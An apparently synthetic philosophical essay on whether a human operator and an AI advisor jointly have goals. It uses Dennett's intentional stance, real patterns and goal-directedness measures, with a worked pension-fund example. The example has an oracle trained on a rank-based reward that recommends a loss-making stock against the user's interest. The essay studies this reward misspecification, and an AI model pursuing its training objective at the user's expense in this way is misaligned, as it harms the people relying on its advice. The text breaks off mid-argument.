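# Does attributing beliefs and goals to a human and their AI advisor together predict behaviour better than attributing them to the human alone?

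## Advisors, operators and three ways of predicting behaviour

People predict one another mostly by guessing what the other person believes and wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that anything we can predict well enough this way, human or not, really has beliefs and desires. His test doesn't limit what counts as the system being predicted, so a forecaster can apply it to a person alone or to a person together with a source of advice they rely on, such as an AI system that answers questions. Evidence can settle, at least in part, whether including the source of advice ever improves predictions.

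Suppose a manager runs a pension fund's share portfolio and wants steady income with few large losses. Every Monday the manager asks a forecasting system which of fifty stocks will do best over the coming week, and then trades. The system is the advisor, the manager is the operator, and together they are the pair. The advisor only answers the question, so the pair's behaviour is the manager's trades. Someone could try to predict those trades by assuming that the manager wants steady income, or by assuming that the manager and the system together want to hold each week's best-performing stock. The question is which assumption predicts more of the trades correctly. The case is simplified, but real firms do use AI in investment research. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that this use is growing and that the firms are uneasy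 about relying on it.

The question comes from AI safety research. An AI that acts in the world could do great damage if it had the wrong goals, so some researchers proposed systems that only answer questions, usually called oracles. *Thinking inside the box*, an early paper on the idea, found that controlling an oracle would be hard. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a question-answering "Scientist AI" as a safer path than AI agents, but conceded that an oracle may count as an indirect agent because users act on its answers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stated that a language model answering questions in a persistent world is an agent whose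 actions are text. The newest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof covers only the predictor, not people who misuse honest predictions, and it does not rule out a larger agent that includes the predictor. A predictor and a manager who carries out its every answer might together form such an agent.

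### The three stances

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) compares three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In principle it always works, but nobody could forecast a week's trades from the state of the manager's neurons.

The design stance ignores the physics and assumes that a thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The assumption fails when the thing breaks. Predicting what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do, for example, requires physics. Dennett extended the stance to plants and bodily organs, and it extends as naturally to AI systems, whose training selects for some behaviour over others. Someone who knows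 only that training rewarded the advisor for naming the week's best stock can predict a good deal about its answers.

A forecaster using the intentional stance first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. They work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have on the same basis. They predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

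Dennett gave rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. The forecaster credits it with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available, so a manager who sat through a company's earnings call is credited with knowing about the earnings. The forecaster then attributes the desires nearly everybody has, such as survival and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes is a good means to them. What people say about their own wishes is also strong evidence. Nobody could guess from behaviour alone that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but the diner's word settles it. The manager's written mandate for the fund is similar evidence, and it has the advantage of predating any trade. The forecaster initially assumes the system reasons perfectly and lowers that standard when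 circumstances require.

Dennett admitted that attributing beliefs and desires is notoriously bad at predicting exactly what stock traders will buy and sell, though it can support great confidence in looser forecasts, such as that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. He thought the looseness was a strength. In one of his thought experiments, Martians with complete knowledge of physics watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict every motion of the fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords, but they miss that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires sees that regularity, which compresses a great deal of physical detail but introduces some noise.

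Dennett claimed that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by the intentional strategy. Interpretivism is the more general view that having beliefs and goals consists in being reliably interpretable or predictable as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes this view to both Dennett and Donald Davidson, and applies it to AI agents built on language models.

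Many people find the view too permissive. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, objects that it makes agency seem to depend on the observer, and prefers to ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Dennett answered a version of this objection in 1981, saying that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts once adopted is a perfectly objective matter. That reply seems good enough here, because two people who disagree about whether a manager and an advisor could jointly want anything can still check whose forecasts came true.

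The criterion also doesn't require the system to be a single organism. Dennett wrote of "any system", and his examples include people, clams and thermostats. Philosophers dispute whether a group can believe anything in its own right, but the predictive test doesn't depend on the answer.

### The lectern

A test this open could count everything as having beliefs and goals. Dennett's own example was the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, the intentional stance predicts that it will stay put, and this prediction is always correct.

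Dennett disqualified the lectern as a believer because people already knew it would do nothing and chose a belief and a desire to fit, so the attribution didn't help them predict anything new. Any claim about a human and their AI advisor has to meet a condition that is harder than it looks, which is that attributing beliefs and goals to the pair must add predictive power that people didn't already have.

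Attributing a joint goal to a manager and an advisor is useful only if it predicts something that the manager's habits don't. If we wait for the trades and then say the pair wanted exactly those trades, the goal fits perfectly but predicts nothing, as when we say that a lectern stays put because it wants to. If the manager has followed the system's last forty answers, we can predict that the manager will follow the next one. That forecast is probably good, but it relies only on habit, and adding a joint desire wouldn't improve it. A joint goal might improve on the habit by predicting what kind of stock the manager will buy before Monday's answer arrives, or what the manager will do when the answer conflicts with one of the fund's rules.

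So the forecaster must decide in advance what goal to attribute to the pair, based on something other than the trades. The obvious source is the advisor's training objective, the quantity its training rewarded.

### Four models of the same trades

Armstrong and O'Rourke happen to discuss an oracle very like the one in the opening case. Its users give it a list of companies, ask which stock will perform best over the next week, act on the answer, and afterwards reward it by the formula

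R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of stocks on the list and r is the place that the named stock takes in the week's ranking. Naming the winner earns 1 and naming the worst performer earns 0. How much money the users made or lost does not enter into it.

That omission can matter a lot. Suppose one of the manager's fifty stocks is a biotech company awaiting the result of a drug trial. The trial has a 0.7 probability of success. If it succeeds, the share gains 20 per cent and finishes first. If it fails, the share loses half its value and finishes last. Suppose also that a utility on the list will reliably finish twentieth. The expected reward is 0.7 for naming the biotech and 30/49, or about 0.61, for naming the utility. An advisor that does well on its training objective will therefore name the biotech, even though that share's expected return is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50, a loss of 1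 per cent.

The manager hears only the company's name. Four models then give four different forecasts of what happens next.

| Model | What the forecaster goes by | Forecast for that Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-alone | The manager's own goal of steady income with few large losses; no account of the advice | No biotech; the manager keeps the utilities |
| Informed-operator | The same goal, plus the belief, formed on hearing the answer, that the biotech will probably do best | A small purchase or none, since the manager also knows that a failed trial could halve the price |
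| Advisor-only | The advisor's training objective and nothing else | All the spare cash into the biotech |
| Pair | One goal, to hold the stock with the best expected place in the ranking, and one stock of beliefs: the advisor's forecast together with the manager's knowledge that no holding may exceed 5 per cent of the fund | A purchase right up to the 5 per cent limit, sold the next Monday if the answer changes |

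If the manager buys up to the limit and sells a week later, the pair model has predicted that trade best. One trade is weak evidence, and comparing the models over many trades requires a scoring rule, such as the log score, that accounts for how confident each forecast was.

The advisor-only model need not involve the intentional stance, because a forecaster can treat the objective as a fact about the advisor's design without supposing that the advisor wants anything. The model goes wrong when trades depend on something only the manager contributes, here the 5 per cent limit. If the pair model could not predict even those trades better, attributing a joint goal would be a roundabout way of describing an advisor whose recommendations the manager merely carries out.

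The operator-alone model is the easiest to beat, because any model that accounts for people acting on what others tell them will predict better. Beating it is therefore almost no evidence for attributing beliefs and goals to the operator and advisor together. Someone who hears a forecast of rain takes an umbrella, but we can explain this without attributing a shared desire to keep dry to that person and the weather service. In one of Dennett's examples, an observer overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking a caller who is bringing the boss to dinner to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home. The observer predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. That prediction depends on what Mrs Gardner said, but it requires attributing beliefs and desires only to the caller.

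This is why the informed-operator model is the strongest rival. Dennett's rules already cover beliefs that people hold because somebody told them. His first example of how a person comes to believe something false is a man who believes that p because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is pretty clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. The manager relies on the advisor in the same way. The manager correctly believes that the system named the biotech and that its record is good, sees no sign of tampering, and so comes to believe that the biotech will do best. A forecaster who applied Dennett's method properly to the manager alone would have used the advice from the start, and would arrive at the operator-alone model only by overlooking it.

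The pair model therefore has to predict something that the manager's own goals do not, even after the forecaster has credited the manager with everything learned from the advice. Buying the biotech up to the limit looks like such a case. A defender of the informed-operator model could reply that the manager may trust the advisor enough to think the biotech safe, in which case buying it does serve steady income, or that the manager may have wanted weekly winners all along, despite the mandate. Both replies are reasonable. A forecaster can check the first by asking the manager for odds on the biotech before the trade, and the second by looking at how the manager invested before the advisor arrived. But the lectern condition applies equally to single-person and joint explanations, so the defender may not wait for the trades and then choose the degree of trust or the secret ambition that fits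 them.

Even if the pair model predicted better, the manager would still have beliefs. Dennett allowed that two different patterns can both be objectively present in a person's behaviour. The same manager may be entirely predictable as an individual at home but predictable only as half of a pair on Monday mornings.

Evidence for or against the pair model has to come from cases in which the advisor's training objective and the operator's own goal are best served by different acts. If this manager had worked for a fund whose declared purpose was to hold each week's best-placed stock, the informed-operator and pair models would have made the same forecast every Monday, and no record of trades could have distinguished them.

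## When a pattern in behaviour is real

Even if the pair model forecasts the manager's trades best, a sceptic could still call the joint goal a convenient fiction. Philosophers have made the same complaint about ordinary human beliefs, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered it by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Many other points are just as precise but useless, such as Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. He thought beliefs were like centres of gravity because attributing them reveals patterns that make behaviour predictable. He then had to explain what makes a pattern real.

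### Nine hundred dots

Dennett started with an example simpler than behaviour, a computer-printed frame of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. He printed six such frames, adding more random noise to some than to others. In one frame the bars are almost perfect, in others they show through heavy speckling, and in the last the noise has erased them.

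A person can send any of these frames to someone else dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this the bit map. For the cleanest frame, it is shorter to describe the bars and then list the dots that don't fit. If there are nine such dots, and giving the position of each takes about ten bits, the list takes about 90 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random when no description much shorter than the series itself will reproduce it. Dennett applied the same idea to patterns, counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it".

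The last part of that definition matters for the noisier frames. In two of them the noise level is 25 per cent, so about 225 dots are wrong. Listing 225 positions would take more than 2,000 bits, and a sender who knew no other method would conclude that the frame had no pattern. But a better code can exploit the fact that three dots in four are right. On average it needs

−(0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 0.81 bits per dot

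or about 730 bits for the frame, plus a short description of the bars. That beats 900, so the bars are a real pattern even if the sender never thinks of the better code. If half the dots are wrong, the same formula gives a full bit per dot and the pattern is gone.

A sender cannot save bits by naming a frame "F" and sending only that letter. Dennett pointed out that the naming system would have to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, which would make the names as long as the bit map. For the same reason, a joint goal that merely restates the pair's trades takes as many bits as listing them.

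### Jones and Brown

Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both make money from them. In Dennett's story, Jones and Brown bet on what the next dot will be. Jones bets that the dots will form plain bars, expects to be wrong fairly often, and chooses his odds accordingly. Brown has found some regularity in the dots that Jones dismisses as noise. Brown's description is more complicated, but he is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction, while Jones can place more bets and is getting just as rich.

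Dennett thought the choice between a simple, noisy description and a complicated, accurate one depends on how serious mistakes would be and how much effort the forecaster can spare. Engineers choose the simpler description when they use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate.

Suppose Jones and Brown bet instead on what the manager buys each Monday. Jones bases his predictions on the manager's wish for steady income. Four times in five the manager does buy something steady. The rest of the time the manager buys something like the biotech, which Jones puts down to boredom or a bad week. Brown knows what the advisor's training rewarded, and he notices that the strange purchases come on Mondays when a volatile share has the best expected place in the ranking, even if its expected return is poor. Anyone who knows the advisor's objective can see a pattern in the purchases that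 Jones treats as noise.

Suppose the record shows only whether each purchase was a steady one. By the formula above, Jones needs about 0.72 bits per Monday to correct for his 20 per cent error rate and Brown needs about 0.29 for his 5 per cent, so Brown saves a little over 0.4 bits a week. But Brown also has to state the advisor's objective and how it affects the trades. If that takes 500 bits (about sixty typed characters), his description becomes the shorter one after some 1,150 Mondays, or 22 years. It would do so sooner if the record also showed which of the fifty stocks the manager bought. Brown has more work to do each week as well, because betting before the advisor answers requires forecasts of fifty share prices about as good as the advisor's own.

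So far Brown has beaten only Jones, who ignores the advice. A third bettor who used the informed-operator model might predict the biotech purchases as well as Brown does.

### What could change without changing the trade

The Martians in *True Believers* could predict every movement a stockbroker makes in placing an order and still miss what those movements have in common with other ways of placing it. Dennett compared them to someone who studies an engine without realising that a different spark plug would fit the same socket. In society too, he wrote, many different people and actions could fill the same role with much the same effect, and at some points what happens next depends only on what somebody believes or wants. A Martian could predict the arrival of Mrs Gardner's dinner guests only by calculating a great many details, including that their car would slow down at a junction five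 miles away and so avoid a crash. Those details would not show the Martian which changes would have kept the guests from coming.

We can test whether a pattern in the behaviour of a manager and an advisor is real by changing one thing at a time. The wording of the advice is the simplest thing to change. Dennett's example in *Real Patterns* is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The size of the crowd would depend less on the sign's colour or lettering than on what passers-by take it to mean. If the manager buys the biotech however the advisor phrases its answer, the decision depends on the answer's content. If the manager buys only when the answer sounds confident, a forecaster needs to know the tone, and predictions based on a joint goal that leaves it out will be poor.

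We could also replace the manager with someone who wants rapid growth but works under the same 5 per cent limit. If the trades stay the same, the first manager's wish for steady income wasn't affecting them. Or we could keep the manager and bring in an advisor whose training rewarded expected return. That advisor would not name the biotech, which loses 1 per cent on average. If the manager still buys such shares, the taste for gambling came from the manager.

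These swaps are more informative than a longer record of ordinary Mondays because they separate influences that normally occur together. Dennett thought that finding such a predictive pattern is finding a causal power, one that experimenters can test by varying the conditions.

### Ella

Later in the paper, Jones and Brown are rival interpreters of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but their idealised pictures of her differ, and so do some of their predictions. In one case, Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argued that even if she does, it doesn't necessarily mean Brown understood her better. Brown has also made mistakes, such as predicting the wrong dinner order, and has dismissed them as noise, so Jones is entitled to do the same here. If both interpretations predict well over the long run, and neither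 man can find a pattern in the other's successes that would improve his own account, then in Dennett's view no deeper fact settles which one describes Ella's real beliefs.

Donald Davidson, whose view was otherwise close to Dennett's, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought this understated how much interpretations can differ, since the two scales never give different predictions. But he did not accept every interpretation. An interpreter is wrong about Ella if they insist that she did not think the gun was loaded, explain this by saying she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then explain that mistake by some further fantasy.

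The manager can want steady income while the manager and the AI advisor, as a pair, want the week's best-placed stock, and both goals can be real even where they conflict. The manager's goal might predict what happens to the fund's long-term holdings, while the pair's goal predicts what the fund buys on Mondays.

But this tolerance applies only when each model's successes are scattered. If the pair model does better mainly on Mondays when the advisor names a volatile share, its successes have a pattern, and anyone who attributes goals to the manager alone should revise their model to account for it. The obvious revision is to add the manager's trust in the advisor. If that works, the case for a separate joint goal becomes much weaker.

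### Where a joint goal would be

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. This view would count against a joint goal being real, since a manager and a computer share no brain and the goal might not be represented in either of them.

Dennett replied to Fodor with another set of frames. This time the program scattered black dots most thickly around five centres and let them thin out gradually, so the bars had no edges. It then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the frame and changed all the dots inside it to the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no instruction in the program described a bar with sharp edges. A process can therefore produce a tidy pattern without starting from one. In the same way, a joint goal could arise from the advisor's training, the manager's habits and the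 fund's rules together without anyone having adopted it, though the frames show only that this is possible.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than talk of beliefs that people would give up such talk. Dennett thought that a description at the level of neurons might be so unwieldy that it hardly improved on the bit map. Richard Rorty thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett answered that astrologers also see patterns, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. The same test is useful here because people who like to describe themselves and their AI systems as a team could easily encourage one another to see joint goals, and betting on the trades would show whether they were right.

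### Bennett's unity condition

A short description may still be the wrong kind. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objected to Dennett's willingness to credit even thermostats with beliefs. He proposed a stricter rule, that we may attribute beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagined an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One trigger and one movement cover everything it does, so attributing a desire for food adds nothing. Another animal might respond to many different cues with many different movements. If those occasions share only the fact that the animal could do something to get food, or that they resemble occasions when it could, then attributing a desire for food unifies them.

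A manager who buys whatever is named on the screen is like the animal with the tentacles, so the manager's perfect obedience is poor evidence that the manager and the AI advisor share a goal.

Better evidence would come from a manager who sells last week's stock early to free up cash, asks the question again when the system crashes, leaves suspended shares off the list, and buys a fund containing the named stock when the 5 per cent limit rules out buying more of the stock itself. If the only thing these acts have in common is that each brings the portfolio closer to the week's best-placed stock, Bennett's condition supports attributing that goal to something, but it doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the pair or the manager has simply adopted it.

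Bennett used the same rule to decide what an animal wants. A monkey that gives a leopard call might want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or might only want them up a tree. To tell which, we can look for calls that lead the others to do something sensible about a leopard other than climbing. We can use the biotech to test the pair's goal in the same way. It has the best expected place in the ranking but a negative expected return, so buying it is evidence that the goal is rank rather than money.

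### Later versions of the criterion

James Ladyman and Don Ross (2007) thought that Dennett's criterion admitted too many patterns, and wanted to count only those that a full description of the data cannot do without. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, showed that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to enforce this. Anyone could take a real pattern, pad it with a large amount of random noise, and have the padded version count as real as well. They proposed a different test. Write K(D | P) for the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when it has P to work with. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

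K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

This means that P is simpler than Q, and that anyone who already has P gains nothing from Q.

The test makes the dispute between the informed-operator and pair models precise. Let D be the manager's trades, let P be the manager's own goals and the beliefs the manager forms on hearing the advice, and let Q be the beliefs and goals of the pair. If P is simpler and Q doesn't shorten the description of the trades any further, the pair's goal is dispensable. But if P fits only because the forecaster sets a different level of trust for every Monday, P becomes very long, and the joint goal may be simpler and make P dispensable. No general procedure can compute K, so a forecaster has to compare particular models on particular records.

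Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposed that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary. One of Millhouse's examples is a well-known experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The purchase and quick sale of the biotech take little interpretation. But if the manager ignored the advisor for a month, someone who says that the pair was still pursuing the best-placed stock, and that the manager was waiting for a better moment, is supplying most of the pattern themselves.

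McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejected the attempt to separate real patterns from unreal ones. Any set of data can be described as the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder, and the remainder has causes too. For example, oceanographers find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator from the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and local differences from tides and winds. Each pattern may be the subject of one study and be treated as noise in another. McAllister also argued that compression is an unreliable guide to causes, because changing the other influences on the data can change which pattern compresses it best.

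That last argument makes it very hard to settle the matter from a single record of trades. In a calm year the advisor might name mostly utilities, and the manager's wish for steady income would account for nearly all the trades. In a turbulent year the pair's goal might give the shorter description, although neither the manager nor the advisor had changed. McAllister's conclusion that all patterns are real is less troubling, since a forecaster still has to choose which one to use. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, doubted that calling a useful pattern "real" makes any difference to scientific practice.

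In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman suggested a way to rely less on any one set of data, which is to look for several independent kinds of evidence. Scientists usually accept that something exists when it shows up in this way, as atoms did in both chemistry and physics. A joint goal inferred only from trades rests on one kind of evidence. It would be more credible if it also predicted which stocks the manager put on the list each week, and what the manager did on a Monday when the advisor was offline.

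## Measuring what an attributed goal adds to prediction

Forecasts of the manager's trades need a scoring rule that takes confidence into account. Suppose two forecasters expect a steady purchase on Monday, one with probability 0.6 and the other 0.99. If the manager buys the biotech instead, both are wrong, but the second has made a much worse mistake.

The log score reflects that difference. Before each trade, a forecaster gives a probability to each action the manager might take. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the action the manager then took. Full confidence in the right outcome scores 0, and every other forecast scores less. After the biotech purchase, the cautious forecaster scores ln 0.4, or −0.92, and the confident one scores ln 0.01, or −4.61. A forecaster who had given the purchase a probability of 0 would score minus infinity, and no later forecast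 could raise their total.

Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they really think. If the manager buys something steady on 80 per cent of Mondays, a forecaster who says 0.8 every week will average

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.99 every week will average a log score of −0.93, which is worse than the −0.69 anyone can get by always giving 0.5.

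Predictive gain is the difference between two models' average log scores on the same behaviour. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits, so it also measures the savings in description length that made a pattern real for Dennett. The 0.4 bits a week that Brown saved over Jones is a predictive gain of 0.3 nats. Gains add up over a record, so a model that is ahead by a total of 2.3 nats gave the whole record ten times the probability that the other did.

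### From a goal to a forecast

To score how well a goal such as steady income predicts behaviour, a forecaster has to say how reliably someone with that goal would act on it, because the goal alone doesn't give the probability of each action.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) assumed that an agent takes one of the best available actions most of the time and otherwise makes a random mistake. They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their agent model, the triangle wanted to reach a balloon. Their "device" model was a table of reactions, such as turning when there is a wall in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent model scored −11.31 in total and the device model −18.16, so attributing a goal improved the total score by 6.85 nats. When the triangle ran in circles, the device model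 scored more than 19 nats higher. This comparison quantifies Dennett's complaint about the lectern, since attributing a goal adds nothing if it predicts behaviour no better than a simple reaction does.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) built on Dennett's idea to develop a more general measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They define a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its acts well by supposing that it is optimising for that thing. They start with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it serves the goal. For every level of success that an agent could achieve, they then find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the forecaster assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.

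In a single decision, the behaviour that results has the form

P(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here s is the situation, d is an act, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that act, and the sum runs over all available acts. An agent that behaves this way is soft-optimal, meaning it chooses better acts more often than worse ones. The number β is its rationality parameter. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best act more reliably. MEG is the average log score of the soft-optimal model with the best-fitting β, minus the score of random guessing. When there are several decisions, MEG is the sum of their gains.

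Their running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1, so the best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

The average log score is then −0.50, as it was for the manager's steady purchases. Random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. Going from 80% to 100% reliability therefore adds 0.50 nats, more than the 0.19 nats added by going from 50% to 80%.

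In general, MEG lies between zero and the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A weekly choice among fifty stocks could score up to ln 50, or 3.9 nats. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, with a negative β. An operator who always did the opposite of what the advisor said would likewise get a high score with a negative β, so a forecaster should check the sign of β before interpreting a high score as obedience.

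### A goal the trades cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot influence. The advisor's reward R depends on where the *named* stock finishes in the week's ranking. Unless the fund is large enough to move prices, the manager's purchases don't affect that ranking, so the manager's trades would score zero against R even if the manager followed every answer.

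The forecaster must instead attribute a related goal that the trades do affect, such as the rank of the stock the fund holds. The training objective suggests this goal but is not identical to it, so someone has to translate the objective into the goal. Under the lectern condition, they have to do this before they look at the trades.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the goal square in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one square further up. The goal square adds 10 points, each cliff square subtracts 10 and every other square subtracts 1. The researchers measured MEG for the true points system, and also searched for the utility function that best predicted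 the agent's moves.

One experiment mixed random moves into the agent's behaviour. When a tenth of the moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the true points system and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. When half were random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and when nine tenths were random, both were close to zero.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that usually made the best move. The likely reason is that the best-fitting soft-optimal agent earns the same average utility as the real one. Random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of utility, so a few of them lower the real agent's average, and the soft-optimal agent that matches this average behaves far more randomly than the real agent does. An operator who nearly always follows good advice but occasionally makes a ruinous trade could get a misleadingly low score for the same reason.

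In the other experiment, the agent always played optimally while the researchers made the goal easier by widening it from one square to four. The score for the true points system fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 at four squares. Many ways of behaving would satisfy an easy goal, so satisfying it is weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. The best utility function found by the search still scored between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described that behaviour better. Likewise, if nearly any purchase would have served the advisor's objective in some week, the manager's purchase that week is poor evidence for attributing the objective to the pair.

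### One hundred choices

In an invented example, an operator makes 100 choices between two options, and an advisor always recommends the option that its own objective favours. In 60 of the choices, the operator's goal and the advisor's objective favour the same option, and the operator picks it 57 times (95 per cent). In the other 40, they favour different options, and the operator follows the advisor's recommendation 30 times (75 per cent).

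The operator therefore chose the option favoured by their own goal 57 + 10 = 67 times, and the option favoured by the advisor's objective 57 + 30 = 87 times. A soft-optimal model with only one of these goals must give the favoured option the same probability in every choice, and it scores best when that probability equals the observed frequency. The pair model can use one probability when the two goals favour the same option and another when they conflict. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.693.

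| Model | Average log score | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-alone | 0.67 ln 0.67 + 0.33 ln 0.33 = −0.634 | 0.059 |
| Advisor-only | 0.87 ln 0.87 + 0.13 ln 0.13 = −0.386 | 0.307 |
| Pair | 0.6 (0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) + 0.4 (0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = −0.344 | 0.349 |

The pair model predicts choices best, but most of its success comes from the advisor's objective alone. The advisor-only model gives the choice favoured by the advisor's goal a slightly too low probability when the two goals agree and a slightly too high one when they conflict. Correcting both errors improves prediction by only 0.042 nats per choice.

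That margin depends on how often the operator sides with the advisor when their goals conflict. If the operator did so in 95 per cent of conflicts, the advisor-only and pair models would make identical forecasts, and both would gain 0.495 nats. If the operator split the conflicts evenly, the pair model would gain 0.297 nats and each single-goal model only 0.154. The pair model therefore predicts no better than the advisor's objective alone when the operator obeys completely, even though people might take complete obedience as the clearest sign that a human and an AI have merged into one agent. Experiments have to measure how often real people side with an advisor.

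### One agent with two aims

The pair model in the table could be a mere list of two percentages. To count as attributing a goal, it has to describe one agent that wants something. Suppose this agent gives an option w_A points if the advisor's objective favours it and w_O points if the operator's goal favours it, and that it chooses soft-optimally with β equal to 1. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another is then the difference in their points, so

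w_A + w_O = ln (0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

w_A − w_O = ln (0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

Solving these gives a weight of about 2.02 on the advisor's objective and 0.92 on the operator's goal. A single soft-optimal agent with these weights fits the record exactly.

Two weights can reproduce any two percentages other than 0 or 100, so the exact fit is less impressive than it sounds. A rule that predicts 95 per cent in agreement and 75 per cent in conflict, which Orseau and colleagues would call a device, fits equally well without attributing any goal.

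The agent with two aims becomes useful when a new kind of choice arises, because it gives forecasts for two cases that the rule with two percentages doesn't cover. If the options serve the operator's goal equally well, the agent should take the one that better serves the advisor's objective 88 per cent of the time (odds of e^2.02, or about 7.5 to 1). If the options serve the advisor's objective equally well, it should take the one that better serves the operator's goal 72 per cent of the time.

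### The price of a second weight

Adding an adjustable number to a model can never worsen its best fit to the record it was fitted to, and will nearly always improve that fit a little by chance. Statisticians therefore penalize each added number. A common penalty, from the Bayesian information criterion, is half of ln n nats for a record of n choices, because n choices determine the number to a precision of roughly one part in the square root of n, and stating it that precisely takes about half of ln n nats.

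The pair model has two weights and the advisor-only model has one. Over 100 choices, the second weight improves the fit by 100 × 0.0423 = 4.23 nats, which exceeds the penalty for including it, half of ln 100, or 2.30. Over 40 choices with the same percentages, the improvement is 1.69 nats and the penalty is 1.84, so the advisor-only model is better. The improvement equals the penalty at about 45 choices. A manager who trades once a week would take most of a year to make that many, even if the improvement per choice were as large as it is here.

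Orseau and colleagues average a model's predictions over every possible error rate instead of choosing the best-fitting one. This automatically penalises models with more to adjust, so they don't need a separate penalty. If we average over each percentage in the invented record in the same way, the pair model leads the advisor-only model by 2.29 nats after 100 choices. Someone who began with even odds between the two models should then favour the pair model by about ten to one, which is decent evidence but far from proof.

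Neither method penalises a model for having to specify the advisor's objective. This doesn't affect the comparison between the pair and advisor-only models, since both need the objective, but it favours them over any model that doesn't.

### Seeing the advice and knowing the objective

The table omits the informed-operator model, which can predict exactly as well as the pair model. Suppose the operator cares only about their own goal but isn't sure which option serves it. Their first impression favours one option by odds of about 2.5 to 1. They also trust the advisor, and multiply the odds in favour of the option it recommends by about 7.5, as they would for a source they thought was right 88 per cent of the time. Suppose too that their probability of choosing each option equals the probability they assign to its being the better one.

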